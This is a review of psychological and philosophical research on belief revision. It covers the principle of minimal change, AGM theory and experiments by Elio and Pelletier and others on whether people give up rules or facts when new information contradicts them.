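# Do people revise their beliefs minimally when given an explanation? Evidence from experiments on belief revision

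## What minimal change means and how experiments test it

Belief revision means changing existing beliefs to fit new information that contradicts them. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have mostly asked how a rational agent should do this, while psychologists have studied what people do, usually with short puzzles in which a new statement contradicts earlier ones. Much of the work by both groups concerns minimal change, a revision that gives up no more than consistency requires. Minimalism is the view that people make such revisions, or that they rationally should.

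For example, Anna might believe that if you follow a certain diet, you lose weight, and that John followed this diet. She concludes that he lost weight, but then learns that he did not. In this example, the general if-then statement is the rule, the statement about John's diet is the fact, and the news about his weight is the contradicting information.

Anna can restore consistency in several ways. She can give up the fact and decide that John did not follow the diet. She can give up the rule by rejecting it or by weakening it to "most people who follow this diet lose weight". She can suspend judgement about both. She can also reject the contradicting information, for example by deciding that the scales are wrong.

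Logic shows that the rule, the fact and the contradicting information cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. The philosopher Gärdenfors (1992) illustrates this in *Belief Revision* with a database of four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. Removing any one of the four entries would resolve the contradiction, and logic gives no reason to prefer one removal to another. Even if the owner of the database removes the generalization about swans, they must still decide whether to keep the weaker ones it implied, such as that all European swans except the one in the trap are white. Similarly, if Anna gives up the rule about the diet, she may or may not still believe that the diet works for everybody except John.

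### The case for minimal change

Some principle beyond logic has to guide the choice, and the obvious candidate is to change as little as possible. Anna's beliefs took effort to acquire, and most of them are useful to her. One surprise about John's weight is no reason to discard what she knows about nutrition or about John.

William James (1907) gave the best-known early statement of this idea in *What Pragmatism Means*. When a new experience puts a person's old opinions under strain, James writes, the person tries to save as many of them as possible, changing one and then another until some new idea reconciles the old opinions with the experience "with a minimum of modification". His example is radium, which gave off heat indefinitely and so seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Physicists came to accept that the heat was energy already present inside the atoms, a view that extended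 the old idea of energy while altering it as little as possible.

The physicists restored consistency by finding an explanation that added something new to their picture of the atom, rather than simply dropping a belief. For James, minimal change is mainly a test of which explanations people will accept. They would never accept a far-fetched one that violated all their preconceptions. The passage therefore gives weaker support than it appears to for an account of minimal change that leaves out explanation.

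The philosopher Gilbert Harman is often associated with the simplest measure of change, which counts the beliefs added and the beliefs given up. Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987) explore measures of this sort in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, but they give two principles. Other things being equal, a change should be small, and it should make the resulting beliefs fit together better as explanations. A larger change can therefore be the right one if it explains more.

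One proposal about how much a change in belief must explain is that new beliefs must never outnumber new explanations. Harman and colleagues reject it with an example. Albert tells you that Jack is a philosopher, and you infer that Albert believes this and wants you to know it. You have added two beliefs and gained one explanation, of why Albert said it. The proposal would forbid this kind of inference, which is often perfectly reasonable. They conclude that balancing small change against coherence is more complicated than comparing totals, and they admit to disagreeing among themselves about whether simple counting can work at all. An experiment in which people accept extra beliefs for the sake of an explanation would therefore count against the counting rule, but hardly against Harman and colleagues' view.

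The most developed formal theory in this tradition is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes it as the dominant theory of belief revision. The field has philosophical roots, and *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) also traces it to 1970s artificial intelligence research on how to revise a database.

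AGM describes an ideal reasoner who already believes everything that their beliefs logically imply. The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a belief and its consequences. Contraction removes a belief and enough others that the removed belief no longer follows from the rest. Revision combines the two. To accept that John did not lose weight, Anna first removes "John lost weight" by contraction and then adds "John did not lose weight" by expansion. In symbols, K * p = (K − ¬p) + p, where K is the set of old beliefs, p is the new information and ¬p is its denial.

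A set of postulates then limits what counts as a rational revision. The resulting beliefs must include the new information, and they must be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. Two wordings of the same information must lead to the same result. If the information conflicts with none of the existing beliefs, the reasoner simply adds it. Gärdenfors says the motive behind the postulates is informational economy, the idea that a reasoner should avoid losing information unnecessarily because it takes effort to acquire.

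Lost information is hard to quantify, however, so Gärdenfors uses entrenchment instead. People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, and when they have to give one up, they give up the least entrenched first. Entrenchment ranks beliefs without assigning them numbers, but the ranking must meet some constraints. For instance, if one belief implies another, the implied belief must be at least as entrenched, because anyone who gives it up also has to give up the belief that implies it.

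AGM by itself does not predict whether people will generally give up rules or facts. In the diet example, if Anna watched John eat every meal, the fact will be well entrenched and she will probably give up the rule. If she read about the diet in a careful clinical trial and heard about John's eating habits from his cousin, she will probably give up the fact. Predicting a general preference requires a further assumption about what people entrench or how to measure change.

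### Doubts about the principle

Taken literally, the advice to keep as many old beliefs as possible leads to absurd results. Suppose Anna is an ideal reasoner who believes that John lost weight. She then also believes "John lost weight or it snowed in Lima yesterday" and "John lost weight or it did not snow in Lima yesterday", since both follow logically. Together they imply that John lost weight, so when she withdraws that belief she cannot keep both. But if she must keep as much as possible, she has to keep one of them. If she keeps the first and then adds the belief that John did not lose weight, it follows that it snowed in Lima yesterday.

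The same reasoning works for any statement, so Anna ends up with an opinion on every question. Gärdenfors reports this as a general theorem. He also reports what happens under the most cautious policy, where a reasoner keeps only the beliefs common to all the largest sets that could survive the contraction. After that revision, Anna believes only the new information and what follows from it. In AGM, the reasoner takes a middle course by selecting the best of these sets and keeping the beliefs common to all the selected sets.

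Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, argues more radically that AGM never really followed the principle of minimal change, which many of its exponents, Rott included, had presented as its guiding idea. One argument is that comparing the sets of changed beliefs does not pick out a smallest revision. If Anna gives up the fact, she loses an old belief that she would keep if she gave up the rule, namely "John lost weight or John followed the diet". If she gives up the rule, she gains a belief that she would not gain by giving up the fact, namely "John followed the diet and did not lose weight". Neither set of changes contains the other, and Rott proves that this holds for any two different revisions in response to information that contradicts the old beliefs, so long as both resulting sets of beliefs are consistent and logically complete.

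Another of Rott's arguments concerns entrenchment, or how firmly a belief is held. His formal example, which has the same structure as the diet case, shows that the standard AGM construction can abandon a more entrenched belief and keep a less entrenched one. Suppose Anna holds the rule, as it applies to John, more firmly than the fact that he was following the diet. Suppose she also believes, more firmly than either, that if John did not lose weight, he was following the diet, because he quits a diet only once it works. When she learns that he did not lose weight, she infers that he was following the diet and has to give up the rule.

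Rott also observes that the postulates do not protect old beliefs when new information contradicts them, which is the case that matters most. Only the postulates for new information that is consistent with old beliefs can be read in terms of minimal change. These are claims about what formal theories contain, and Rott explicitly declines to say whether people ought to be conservative. But they imply that people who make large revisions in an experiment do not necessarily violate AGM.

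### The same revision under two measures

To test whether people revise their beliefs minimally, researchers need a way to tell a smaller revision from a larger one. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, reports that nobody has yet designed a generally satisfactory measure of the distance between two sets of beliefs. One difficulty is that avoiding losses can conflict with avoiding additions. Schulte imagines someone who believes that two objects are on a table and then learns that at least one of them is not. This person can keep believing that the first object is there only by adding the belief that the second is not. Adding no belief about either object in particular means giving up the belief about the first.

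The answer also depends on how one defines a belief state, which Gärdenfors (1991) treats as central to the problem in *Belief Revision and Relevance*. *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, by Elio and Pelletier, describes the two conceptions that matter for the experiments. In the first, a belief state is a list of sentences, from which a person may or may not draw further conclusions. In the second, it is a model of how the world would be if the beliefs were true, and the model already includes those conclusions.

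One way to measure a change in belief is to count the conclusions that lose their support when a sentence is given up. If Anna knows of nine other people who follow the diet, the rule supports the conclusion that each of them loses weight. If she rejects the rule, she loses support for all nine conclusions and for any she might have drawn about people she has yet to meet. If she gives up the fact instead, she loses only the conclusion about John's weight, which the contradicting information has already ruled out. By this measure, giving up the fact is a much smaller change.

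A model of John's situation has two items, whether he followed the diet and whether he lost weight, and Anna begins with both true. The contradicting information makes the second one false. If she gives up the rule, John still followed the diet but did not lose weight, so one truth value has changed. If she keeps the rule and gives up the fact that he followed the diet, both have changed. On this count, giving up the rule is the smaller change. Dropping the rule does not add to the count because the rule is not an item in the model; it only restricts which combinations of items can occur. Adding the nine other dieters to the model makes no difference, since they can all still lose weight whether or not Anna believes the rule.

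The simple tally associated with Harman gives yet another result, a tie between the possible repairs. Anna started with three explicit beliefs: the rule, the fact and the conclusion that John lost weight. Whichever repair she chooses, she gives up two of them and adds one, that he did not lose weight.

| What is counted | Giving up the fact | Giving up the rule | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
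| Conclusions about other people that lose support | 0 | 9 | Giving up the fact |
| Truth values that flip in a model of John's situation | 2 | 1 | Giving up the rule |
| Explicit beliefs added or given up | 3 | 3 | Neither |

One participant's answer can therefore score as minimal or excessive, depending on a choice the researcher made beforehand. Psychologists who treat giving up the fact as the minimal repair rely on the count of lost conclusions. A general rule does carry more information than a single observation, but relying on this count means assuming that a person who gives up the rule gives up all of it. If Anna instead weakens the rule to allow for John, or for people who eat twice as much at weekends, she can still expect most of the nine to lose weight, so she loses few conclusions. A finding that people prefer to revise rules is poor evidence against minimalism unless we also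 know what they put in the rule's place.

### The standard task and the rival hypothesis

Most of the experiments use some version of the diet puzzle. Participants read a rule and a fact, and sometimes also read the conclusion or draw it themselves. The experimenter then gives them contradicting information, tells them to accept it, and asks what they now believe. Elio and Pelletier used this design with a conditional sentence, a non-conditional sentence and the conclusion that follows from the two. They acknowledge that it simplifies real life. The "beliefs" are sentences that participants agree to treat as true, which is not the same as believing them, and each sentence is either true, false or uncertain, with no finer degrees of confidence.

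The instruction to accept the contradicting information also matters, because in practice people often reject, ignore or reinterpret evidence that conflicts with their views. James thought that by far the most usual response was to ignore the awkward facts altogether or abuse the people who report them. Elio and Pelletier acknowledge this resistance and deliberately start after it has been overcome. The standard task can therefore show what people change once they accept that they must give something up, but it provides little evidence about when they change their minds.

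According to the explanatory hypothesis, a rival to minimalism, people resolve a contradiction by explaining how it arose, and the explanation determines which beliefs they change. They might think of a disabling condition, a circumstance that prevents a rule's usual result, as when a match fails to light because it is wet. The resulting revision is not necessarily minimal.

To separate the two views, an experiment has to show people changing their beliefs more than consistency requires. They could do this in three distinct ways. One is to give up a rule when giving up a fact would be enough. This is the easiest to observe, but as the table shows, it exceeds the minimum on only one of the counts.

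They might also give up related beliefs, which the new information does not contradict but which are linked to a belief it does contradict. Suppose Anna also believes that the diet gives people enough iron, and has concluded that John has enough. News about his weight does not contradict that conclusion. She still has her reason for it if she keeps the fact, but she loses that reason if she gives up the fact, and theorists disagree about what she should do then. Gärdenfors contrasts a foundations theory, on which people should drop beliefs that have lost their justification, with a coherence theory, on which they can keep any belief that fits with the rest. A minimalist who accepts the coherence theory would say that Anna should keep believing John has enough iron. If she becomes unsure, her change is not minimal in this sense, but it is consistent with the foundations theory. Denying that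 John has enough iron would go further than either theory asks, and would flip another truth value in the model. Such denials are much stronger evidence against minimal change than a preference for revising rules.

Even here, people may disagree with the experimenter about which beliefs are connected. Gärdenfors proposes that a reasoner should retain every belief that is irrelevant to the new information, but he points out that this requirement cannot be stated in the simple logical models of belief because they do not include relevance. A participant who thinks that weight and iron both depend on how well the body absorbs food has some reason to doubt the belief about iron when the expected weight loss does not occur. That reason is not in the wording of the puzzle, so a scoring scheme based on the wording alone will miss it.

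The last way a revision can exceed the minimum is by adding new beliefs. Anna might conclude that John stopped exercising, which the contradiction doesn't require. This makes her revision larger by one if we count beliefs added or dropped, but no larger if we count flipped truth values, because she had no previous opinion about John's exercise. Minimalists who count only losses can accept the addition, but those who also count additions need a benefit to justify it, which for Harman would be the gain in explanation.

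Experiments also differ in where the explanation comes from, and this affects what they can establish about its role. In some conditions, participants revise their beliefs without any mention of an explanation. These conditions show what people do unprompted, although participants may well be explaining the conflict to themselves silently. In others, participants give a self-generated explanation, and the researcher can check whether they give up the beliefs it implies are false. The explanatory hypothesis predicts a match, but a match does not prove that the explanation came first. Someone who has already decided that John cheated on the diet will naturally write that he cheated when asked why he did not lose weight. Asking for an explanation may also change the result, by prompting people to look for possibilities they would not otherwise have considered.

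A given explanation is one that someone else supplies, so the researcher can control its content and compare people who receive it with people who do not. This makes for a cleaner test of cause and effect, but the explanation is itself new information and can alter what counts as a minimal change. Suppose the experimenter tells Anna that John did not lose weight because he gave up the diet after two days. If she accepts this, she has to abandon the fact just to stay consistent. Whether her revision is more than minimal then depends on whether researchers measure it against the news about John's weight alone or against the news and the explanation together.

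## Elio and Pelletier's tests of minimal change

In 1997 Elio and Pelletier published five experiments on how people resolve contradictions. University students read a few sentences and then some new information, and chose the set of beliefs they thought best reconciled everything. The researchers neither gave them a reason for the conflict nor asked them for one. Three experiments examined which beliefs people give up, and the other two compared people's answers with four formal definitions of minimal change.

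### Giving up the rule

One problem in the first experiment is set on an alien planet. On Monday you know that if an ancient ruin has a protective force field, then aliens called Pylons inhabit it. You also know that no Pylons inhabit the tallest ruin, so you conclude that it has no force field. On Tuesday you learn that it does have one.

Monday's conclusion is an example of modus tollens, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". Modus ponens is the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", which is how Anna concluded that John had lost weight. In a modus ponens version of the Pylon problem, you would start by knowing that there is a force field, conclude that Pylons inhabit the ruin, and then learn that none do.

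In both versions, you end up with the same rule and a ruin that breaks it, because it has a force field but no Pylons. The versions differ only in the order in which you learn these things and in which of them you have to accept. If a belief state is a model of the world, there is no reason to answer the two versions differently. But people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens, so Elio and Pelletier printed the conclusion in both kinds of problem to keep that difficulty from affecting the results.

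Each of the 120 students answered one problem of each kind. Half read science fiction stories, and the other half read problems of the same form about letters and nonsense syllables, such as "If Lex's have a P, then they also have an R". Each problem had three possible answers. In the Pylon problem, for example, students could keep the rule and decide that Pylons do inhabit the ruin, reject the rule and still believe that Pylons do not inhabit it, or reject the rule and become undecided about the Pylons.

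Keeping the rule preserves the most conclusions about other ruins, while rejecting only the rule changes the fewest truth values. Elio and Pelletier included a third answer, which also casts doubt on the fact, because it is a larger change than necessary by almost any standard. Yet participants chose it most often (39.9% of choices), followed by rejecting only the rule (37.9%) and keeping the rule (22.2%).

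In the second experiment, 43 students answered only the symbolic problems, with two more answers to choose from. They could reject both the rule and the fact, or become undecided about both. The table gives the percentage of students who chose each answer in the two experiments.

| Answer | Exp. 1, ponens, symbols | Exp. 1, ponens, stories | Exp. 1, tollens, symbols | Exp. 1, tollens, stories | Exp. 2, ponens | Exp. 2, tollens |
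|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule, reject the fact | 25 | 14 | 33 | 17 | 23 | 26 |
| Reject the rule, keep the fact | 37 | 58 | 28 | 29 | 35 | 12 |
| Reject the rule, doubt the fact | 38 | 29 | 38 | 54 | 12 | 16 |
| Reject both | – | – | – | – | 14 | 2 |
| Doubt both | – | – | – | – | 16 | 44 |

The preference for giving up the rule looks stronger or weaker depending on the baseline. Elio and Pelletier reason that people with no preference would keep the rule half the time, and every figure in the top row is well below 50%. But someone answering at random would keep it only a third of the time in the first experiment and a fifth of the time in the second. By that standard, students clearly avoided keeping the rule in the science fiction stories, but hardly at all in the symbolic problems. Even the effect of the stories is a little uncertain. The main statistical analysis fit the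 data only when it included this effect, but when the researchers tested each kind of problem separately, the effect fell just short of significance (p = .059 and p = .087).

In the Pylon problem, the rule and the newly discovered force field together imply by modus ponens that Pylons inhabit the ruin. Most people find modus ponens easy, yet only 17% of the students who read modus tollens stories chose the corresponding answer, so they were not simply drawing the easiest inference from the new information.

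In the stories, most students rejected only the rule on modus ponens problems, but most also came to doubt the fact on modus tollens problems. Elio and Pelletier suggest two reasons in an earlier report of the same data, *The Effect of Syntactic Form on Simple Belief Revisions and Updates* (1994). Students may prefer positive statements, and so keep a positive fact but become unsure of a negative one. Or they may read the rule causally, in which case the lack of a force field would explain why the ruin has no Pylons. When students learn that there is a force field, that explanation fails, and they begin to doubt that the Pylons are absent.

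If the causal interpretation is right, explanations influenced these revisions even though nobody mentioned one. But the results fit either suggestion, because the facts were all positive in the modus ponens stories and all negative in the modus tollens stories.

### What the instructions and answers left out

The instructions described the initial sentences as true and well established, with "no mistakes", and described the new information as true and well established too. Since the two contradicted each other, students had to disregard part of what they had been told. Elio and Pelletier concede that this may have seemed inconsistent to some students, but report that later studies that called the initial sentences "things believed to be true" gave the same kind of results.

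The students also had no reasons of their own for these beliefs, and this problem is harder to fix. A student who learned the rule about Pylons a minute ago loses nothing by dropping it. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may be more reluctant to abandon beliefs they have worked out for themselves. Their experiments do not test this, because the researchers supplied every belief.

The lists of answers in the first two experiments also gave students no way to express doubt about the rule alone, as Politzer and Carles (2001) point out in *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*. A student who accepted the fact but suspected that the rule had exceptions had to reject the rule outright or doubt the fact as well. In Politzer and Carles's own experiment, 80 students in Paris could deny either statement, merely doubt it, or write their own answer. Across four kinds of argument, 77.8% of choices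 expressed doubt and only 16.6% denial. Some of the apparently excessive revisions in Elio and Pelletier's data may therefore come from people who only mildly doubted the rule.

Byrne and Walsh (2002), in *Contradictions and Counterfactuals*, removed the list and asked 28 students in Dublin to write down what they now believed about similar alien planets. For ordinary if-then rules, students revised the rule in 44% of answers and the fact in 30%, a smaller gap than in most of Elio and Pelletier's problems. Students who revised the rule usually reinterpreted it, for instance by writing that A does not have to lead to B, and seldom called it false.

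Someone who weakens a rule gives up few conclusions, and Elio and Pelletier note that adding a condition to a rule, or allowing exceptions to it, is as good a way to deny it as any other. But a student who wanted to make such a small change had to tick an answer that rejected the rule.

Elio and Pelletier class rejecting both the rule and the fact as inconsistent. This is correct if the rule is about a single case, because Max cannot be a counterexample to the claim that anything with a P has an R if he has no P. But they say in a note that their rules were general, so some other Lex could be the counterexample. The 14% who chose this answer on the modus ponens problem changed more than they needed to, but they did not necessarily contradict themselves.

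People also became uncertain when there was no contradiction. Elio and Pelletier gave the same 120 students problems in which the new information did not conflict with the initial information, and told them so. For example, students read that S's have A's if and only if they have B's, and then learned that Lex, an S, has A. It follows that Lex has B, and 69% of students chose that answer. When the initial sentence was worded in the equivalent form "both or neither", only 52% did, and in the science fiction version only 44%. The rest became undecided about the conclusion and either doubted or rejected the initial sentence.

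These answers conflict with AGM more clearly than anything in the Pylon problem, because AGM requires a reasoner to simply add new information when it doesn't contradict what they already believe. They also suggest that some of the uncertainty in the other problems had little to do with resolving contradictions. Students may have found the sentences hard to understand, or may have taken any later announcement as a hint that something was wrong with the earlier ones.

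### The chain problem

The third experiment used everyday content. In one problem, the rule is that if a university photography club receives funding from student fees and also charges membership dues, then it admits non-student members. The club does both, but its by-laws turn out to exclude non-students. The 35 students could either reject the rule or keep it and question one or both of the facts about the club's finances. They rejected the rule in 82% of their choices, about as often as in the science fiction stories of the first experiment. However, students who kept the rule could not say which of the facts was wrong.

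Another problem in this experiment tested what happens to a related belief. Students started with two rules, "if c then h" and "if h then m", and the fact c, which together imply h and therefore m. They then learned that h is false.

One of the rules in the experiment was that if Carol is in Chicago, she stays at the Hilton. Suppose also, for illustration, that if she stays at the Hilton, she takes a morning swim. You know that Carol is in Chicago, so you conclude that she is at the Hilton and swims in the morning. Then you find out that she is not at the Hilton. You have to give up either the first rule or the belief that she is in Chicago, but you don't have to change your mind about the swim, because she could be swimming somewhere else.

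All the answers kept the second rule, and students divided between them as follows:

| | Undecided about m | Still believe m |
|---|---|---|
| Reject "if c then h" | 52% | 14% |
| Reject c | 29% | 5% |

Altogether, people gave up the belief in m in 81% of choices, although keeping it would have been consistent. This result does not depend on which of the other two beliefs they rejected, so it is unaffected by the dispute over whether giving up a rule is a large change or a small one. Elio and Pelletier call the loss of m a change beyond what the contradiction requires. They suggest that people may be guided more by recognizing that one belief depends on another than by trying to change as few truth values as possible.

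Some computer programs apply the foundations theory by revising their stored beliefs in this way. *Knowledge-base revision* (Papini, 2000) describes truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. These systems store each proposition with its justification and drop any proposition that no longer has one. If such a system dropped the proposition that Carol was staying at the Hilton, it would also drop the proposition that she swims in the morning, because her stay there was the only reason to believe it.

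A minimalist could reply that the students never believed m. They had read two rules and a fact, and someone who had not followed the chain to its end had no belief in m to lose. This reply fails on AGM's idealized picture, in which a reasoner already believes everything that their beliefs imply. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative in which people hold a belief base, a set of beliefs that need not include all its logical consequences. If the base contains only the two rules and the fact, a student who drops the first rule makes the smallest possible revision, removing one item. The belief in m disappears because nothing in the base implies it any more.

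Elio and Pelletier had anticipated part of this reply. Half of the versions listed h and m among the initial beliefs, and the other half left students to infer them. If people became undecided about m only because they had never inferred it, listing it should have led more of them to keep it. The researchers found no such effect, so failing to infer m probably does not explain the result. However, every student answered both versions in the same booklet, a few problems apart, and might have remembered their earlier answer. The answer choices all mentioned m, which would have drawn attention to it even where the initial beliefs did not.

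Listing m does not make it an independent belief, either, because it still appeared as a conclusion, after a "therefore", and students could see what it was inferred from. A stronger test would give them a separate reason to believe it, such as a colleague's report of seeing Carol at the pool. The chain problem is good evidence against the view that people keep every belief they consistently can, but not against the minimalist view that people should keep only beliefs that still have support.

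It also doesn't show that people look for explanations. A student can notice that m has lost its support without wondering why Carol is not at the Hilton. Someone who did explain the conflict, perhaps by supposing that Carol missed her flight, might conclude that m is false, but none of the answers allowed this. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird later studied chains in which one event causes the next.

### Four definitions of minimal change

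In their last two experiments, Elio and Pelletier directly tested whether people make minimal changes, using four definitions of minimal change from research on databases and artificial intelligence. All four represent a belief state as the set of situations that the beliefs allow. After learning something new, the reasoner moves to the situations consistent with the new information that are closest to the old ones. The definitions differ in what counts as "closest".

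Suppose you believe that three lamps, A, B and C, are all on. You then learn that either A is off and the others are on, or A is on and the others are off, and nobody knows which. (The students saw letters or science fiction stories, but one of their problems had exactly this structure.)

*Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (Dalal, 1988) gives the simplest definition of minimal change. You count how many truth values would have to change to reach each new situation, and keep the one that needs the fewest. Turning off A takes one change and turning off B and C takes two, so you conclude that A is off and the others are on. Dalal proved that this method satisfies Gärdenfors's postulates for revision.

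Satoh's definition rules out a set of changes only if that set includes everything in another set and something more. The number of changes alone doesn't matter. Turning off B and C does not include turning off A, so you have no reason to prefer either situation, and you keep both possibilities open.

On Weber's definition, you give up every belief that some smallest change would alter, keep the rest, and add the new information. Here one change alters A and the other alters B and C, so you give up all your old beliefs and are left with just the new information. Satoh's definition gives the same answer here, but the two definitions can give different answers. Suppose you believe that lamps A and B are on, and learn that at least one of them is off. On Satoh's definition, you conclude that exactly one is off, because turning off both includes turning off one and something more. On Weber's,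 you give up your beliefs about both lamps, because either might be the one that changed, and you conclude only that at least one is off.

This is the same kind of case as Schulte's two objects on a table. Dalal uses it to argue for his own definition, which also implies that exactly one lamp is off. He complains that Weber's approach loses all the old knowledge.

Under Borgida's definition, as Elio and Pelletier apply it, you also count changes, but you count separately from each situation that your old beliefs allow. This makes no difference when they allow only one situation, as in the examples so far. Suppose you believe four lamps are either all on or all off, and then learn that either only A is on or only C and D are on. If the lamps were all off, the closest new situation is only A on, which takes one change. If they were all on, the closest is only C and D on, which takes two. You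 keep both possibilities under Borgida's definition, but under Dalal's you keep only the one that takes a single change, so in effect you also decide that the lamps were all off to begin with.

### What people chose instead

In the fourth experiment, the same 120 students as in the first answered five problems, each with two possible answers. One answer always followed from Dalal's definition, and the other always restated the new information. The other definitions match Dalal's on only some problems, so each predicts a different series of five answers.

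Between 78% and 94% of students, depending on the problem, chose to restate the new information. Elio and Pelletier report that almost no student's answers followed any one of the definitions throughout.

The article gives two versions of what Weber's definition predicts. According to the text, a student who followed it would restate the new information on all five problems, but according to the table of problems, the student would do so on only four. The percentages show that at least 39% of the students restated it on all five, so the claim that virtually nobody followed Weber can be true only if the table is right.

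The table does seem to be right. In the problem, students began with the beliefs that A and B are true and D is false. They then learned that A and B are false and that exactly one of C and D is true. Only the beliefs about A and B have to change, so on Weber's definition a student should go on believing that D is false and infer that C is true. But 78% chose the answer that left C and D open. The case against Weber's definition therefore rests on a single problem, but the result is revealing because most students gave up a belief they could easily have kept.

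A simpler explanation is that the students were just copying the new information. They may have thought that the world had changed since the first report, so their old beliefs were out of date. Or they may not have been paying attention, though Elio and Pelletier doubt this because the same students had given different answers to different problems in the first experiment.

The fifth experiment was designed to address this worry. Its 43 students were told to consider both the old and the new information, and each problem offered two more answers. One was a definite answer that fitted the new information but was not a minimal change. The other marked every statement on which the old and new information conflicted as uncertain. The table shows the results for all answers except the definite one that was not minimal, and describes each problem in terms of lamps.

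| Old beliefs, then new information | Restated new information, Exp. 4 | Restated new information, Exp. 5 | Followed Dalal, Exp. 5 | Marked as uncertain, Exp. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D all on or all off; then A on, C and D off | 94% | 58% | 7% | 30% |
| A, B, C and D all on or all off; then only A on, or only C and D on | 89% | 21% | 7% | 37% |
| A and B on, D off; then A and B off, exactly one of C and D on | 78% | 43% | 20% | 37% |
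| A and B on; then at least one of them off | 88% | 30% | 7% | 51% |
| A, B and C on; then only A off, or only A on | 90% | 26% | 21% | 46% |
| A, B and C off; then only A off, or only A on | – | 30% | 7% | 40% |

Far fewer students now restated the new information, so copying cannot account for most of the answers. But the researchers had changed both the instructions and the list of answers, and either change could have caused the drop. Marking statements as uncertain was the most popular answer on four of the six problems, and the answer that followed Dalal's definition was never the most popular.

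Many students also lost information they had just received. On the problem with two lamps, 51% became undecided about both. Taken literally, that answer allows both lamps to be on, the only possibility the new information rules out. Elio and Pelletier suspect that some students meant it as shorthand for the remaining possibilities, but say it is unclear whether the students noticed the loss. They describe such answers as minimal in a different sense, because students kept only what they could believe without doubt after considering everything together.

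The last two problems in the table give the clearest evidence that people were not counting changes. The new information is the same in both, but the old beliefs are reversed. If all three lamps were on, "only A off" is the smaller change, and if all three were off, "only A on" is. People who counted changes would switch from one answer to the other. But about a fifth of students chose "only A off" in each problem (21% and 23%), and 7% chose "only A on" in each. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people prefer situations described by more positive statements, although the statistical test was only marginally significant (p = .057) and each percentage represents at most ten students.

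Elio and Pelletier acknowledge that these two experiments may reveal less about how people measure change than about how they cope with several possibilities. It is easier to remember that B is false and everything else is uncertain than to keep track of two complete descriptions of the world. They point out that people often reason well about very different possibilities outside the laboratory, perhaps because some "explanatory glue" holds the details of each one together. For example, people who know that Carol missed her flight can infer that she is neither in Chicago nor at the Hilton, so they don't need to remember those facts separately. The students had no such explanation to connect A, B and C.

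## Why people give up the rule, and when they keep it

Elio and Pelletier found that people give up the rule more readily than the fact. If people did this generally, it would be evidence against the view that they revise minimally, when change is measured by the number of conclusions a person loses. But the rules in their puzzles may have been harder to believe than the facts, or the result may hold only for some inferences or some kinds of rule.

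### Plausible and implausible rules

Politzer and Carles tested whether people simply drop what they find hard to believe. They wrote pairs of everyday rules that had the same outcome but differed in plausibility, such as "If the teacher is absent, the lecture will be canceled" and "If a chair is lacking, the lecture will be canceled". Nineteen judges rated the rules in each pair about three points apart on a five-point plausibility scale. Another 36 psychology students in Paris then read each rule with a matching fact, such as that the teacher was absent, and learned that the expected result had not happened. They had to deny or doubt either the rule or the fact. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer.

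| | Rule is false | Rule is doubtful | Fact is false | Fact is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible rule | 13 | 31 | 34 | 22 |
| Implausible rule | 43 | 48 | 6 | 3 |

Students questioned the implausible rules in 91% of answers and the plausible ones in 44%. When the rule was plausible, they were slightly more likely to question the fact than the rule.

Politzer and Carles present this as evidence against theories in which entrenchment depends only on a statement's logical form. But in AGM, entrenchment can also depend on content, so the result doesn't count against minimalists who accept AGM. Someone who drops the rule about the missing chair gives up their least entrenched belief, as Gärdenfors would expect.

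Plausibility can't fully explain why people give up the rule, though. Politzer and Carles's other experiment was about an invented planet, so students had no background knowledge to make the rule less plausible than the fact. After a contradicted modus ponens inference, 46% still questioned only the rule and 28% only the fact. After modus tollens, the figures were 61% and 20%.

Students questioned other compound statements at least as often as rules. In one problem, an informant tells a traveller that Klingons and Bagors do not both live in a certain city, a second informant says that Klingons live there, and the traveller arrives to find Bagors. On problems of this form, 59% of students questioned only the compound statement and 21% only the simple one. Politzer and Carles suggest that a statement connecting two claims has more chances of being wrong. If so, people who revise a rule may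 just be doubting the statement that is more likely to be false. But unless the traveller knows more about the city, the compound statement is less likely to be false, because it excludes only one of the four possible combinations of Klingons and Bagors, while the simple statement excludes two.

Dieussaert, De Neys and Schaeken (2005), in *Suppression and Belief Revision, Two Sides of the Same Coin?*, cite an experiment they published with a fourth colleague in 2000, which also showed that the less people believe a rule at the start, the more they revise it. They then question whether people in these experiments revise their belief in the rule at all, because researchers had usually measured belief only after the contradiction. A low rating might reflect doubts that participants already had.

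To check, they asked 22 students in Leuven to rate everyday causal rules, such as "If the match is struck, then it lights". After half an hour of other tasks, the students read the same rules in puzzles that contained a contradiction and rated them again. The average rating fell only from 5.4 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, which was not quite significant (p = .06). The fall was statistically significant only for rules whose result has few other possible causes, and even for those it was at most 0.6 points.

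An experiment with 22 people can easily miss a modest change. Elio (1997), in *What to Believe When Inferences are Contradicted*, had found a larger drop in ratings of similar rules, from an average of about 5.8 to about 4.4 on modus ponens problems. But different people gave the earlier and later ratings, so Elio's figures do not show that anyone changed their mind.

If the fall in belief is as small as Dieussaert and colleagues found, someone who ticks "reject the rule" may only be reporting a doubt they already had. The percentages in forced-choice experiments would then show which statement people trust less, but reveal little about how far their beliefs have moved. In Leuven, people trusted the fact less than the rule. The fact's average rating after the contradiction was between 3.8 and 4.5, depending on the kind of rule.

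### Believability before and after a contradiction

If people give up whatever they find less believable, asking them beforehand which statement they believe more should predict their choice. Hasson and Johnson-Laird (2003) tested this with 32 Princeton students in *Why Believability Cannot Explain Belief Revision*. In one problem, a speaker says that if an experiment followed the correct procedure, the helium is liquid, and another speaker says that the experiment did follow the procedure. In one block of problems, students only said which statement they found more believable. In the other block, they also learned for certain that the helium was not liquid. They first judged whether this was consistent with what the speakers had said, and then chose between the two statements.

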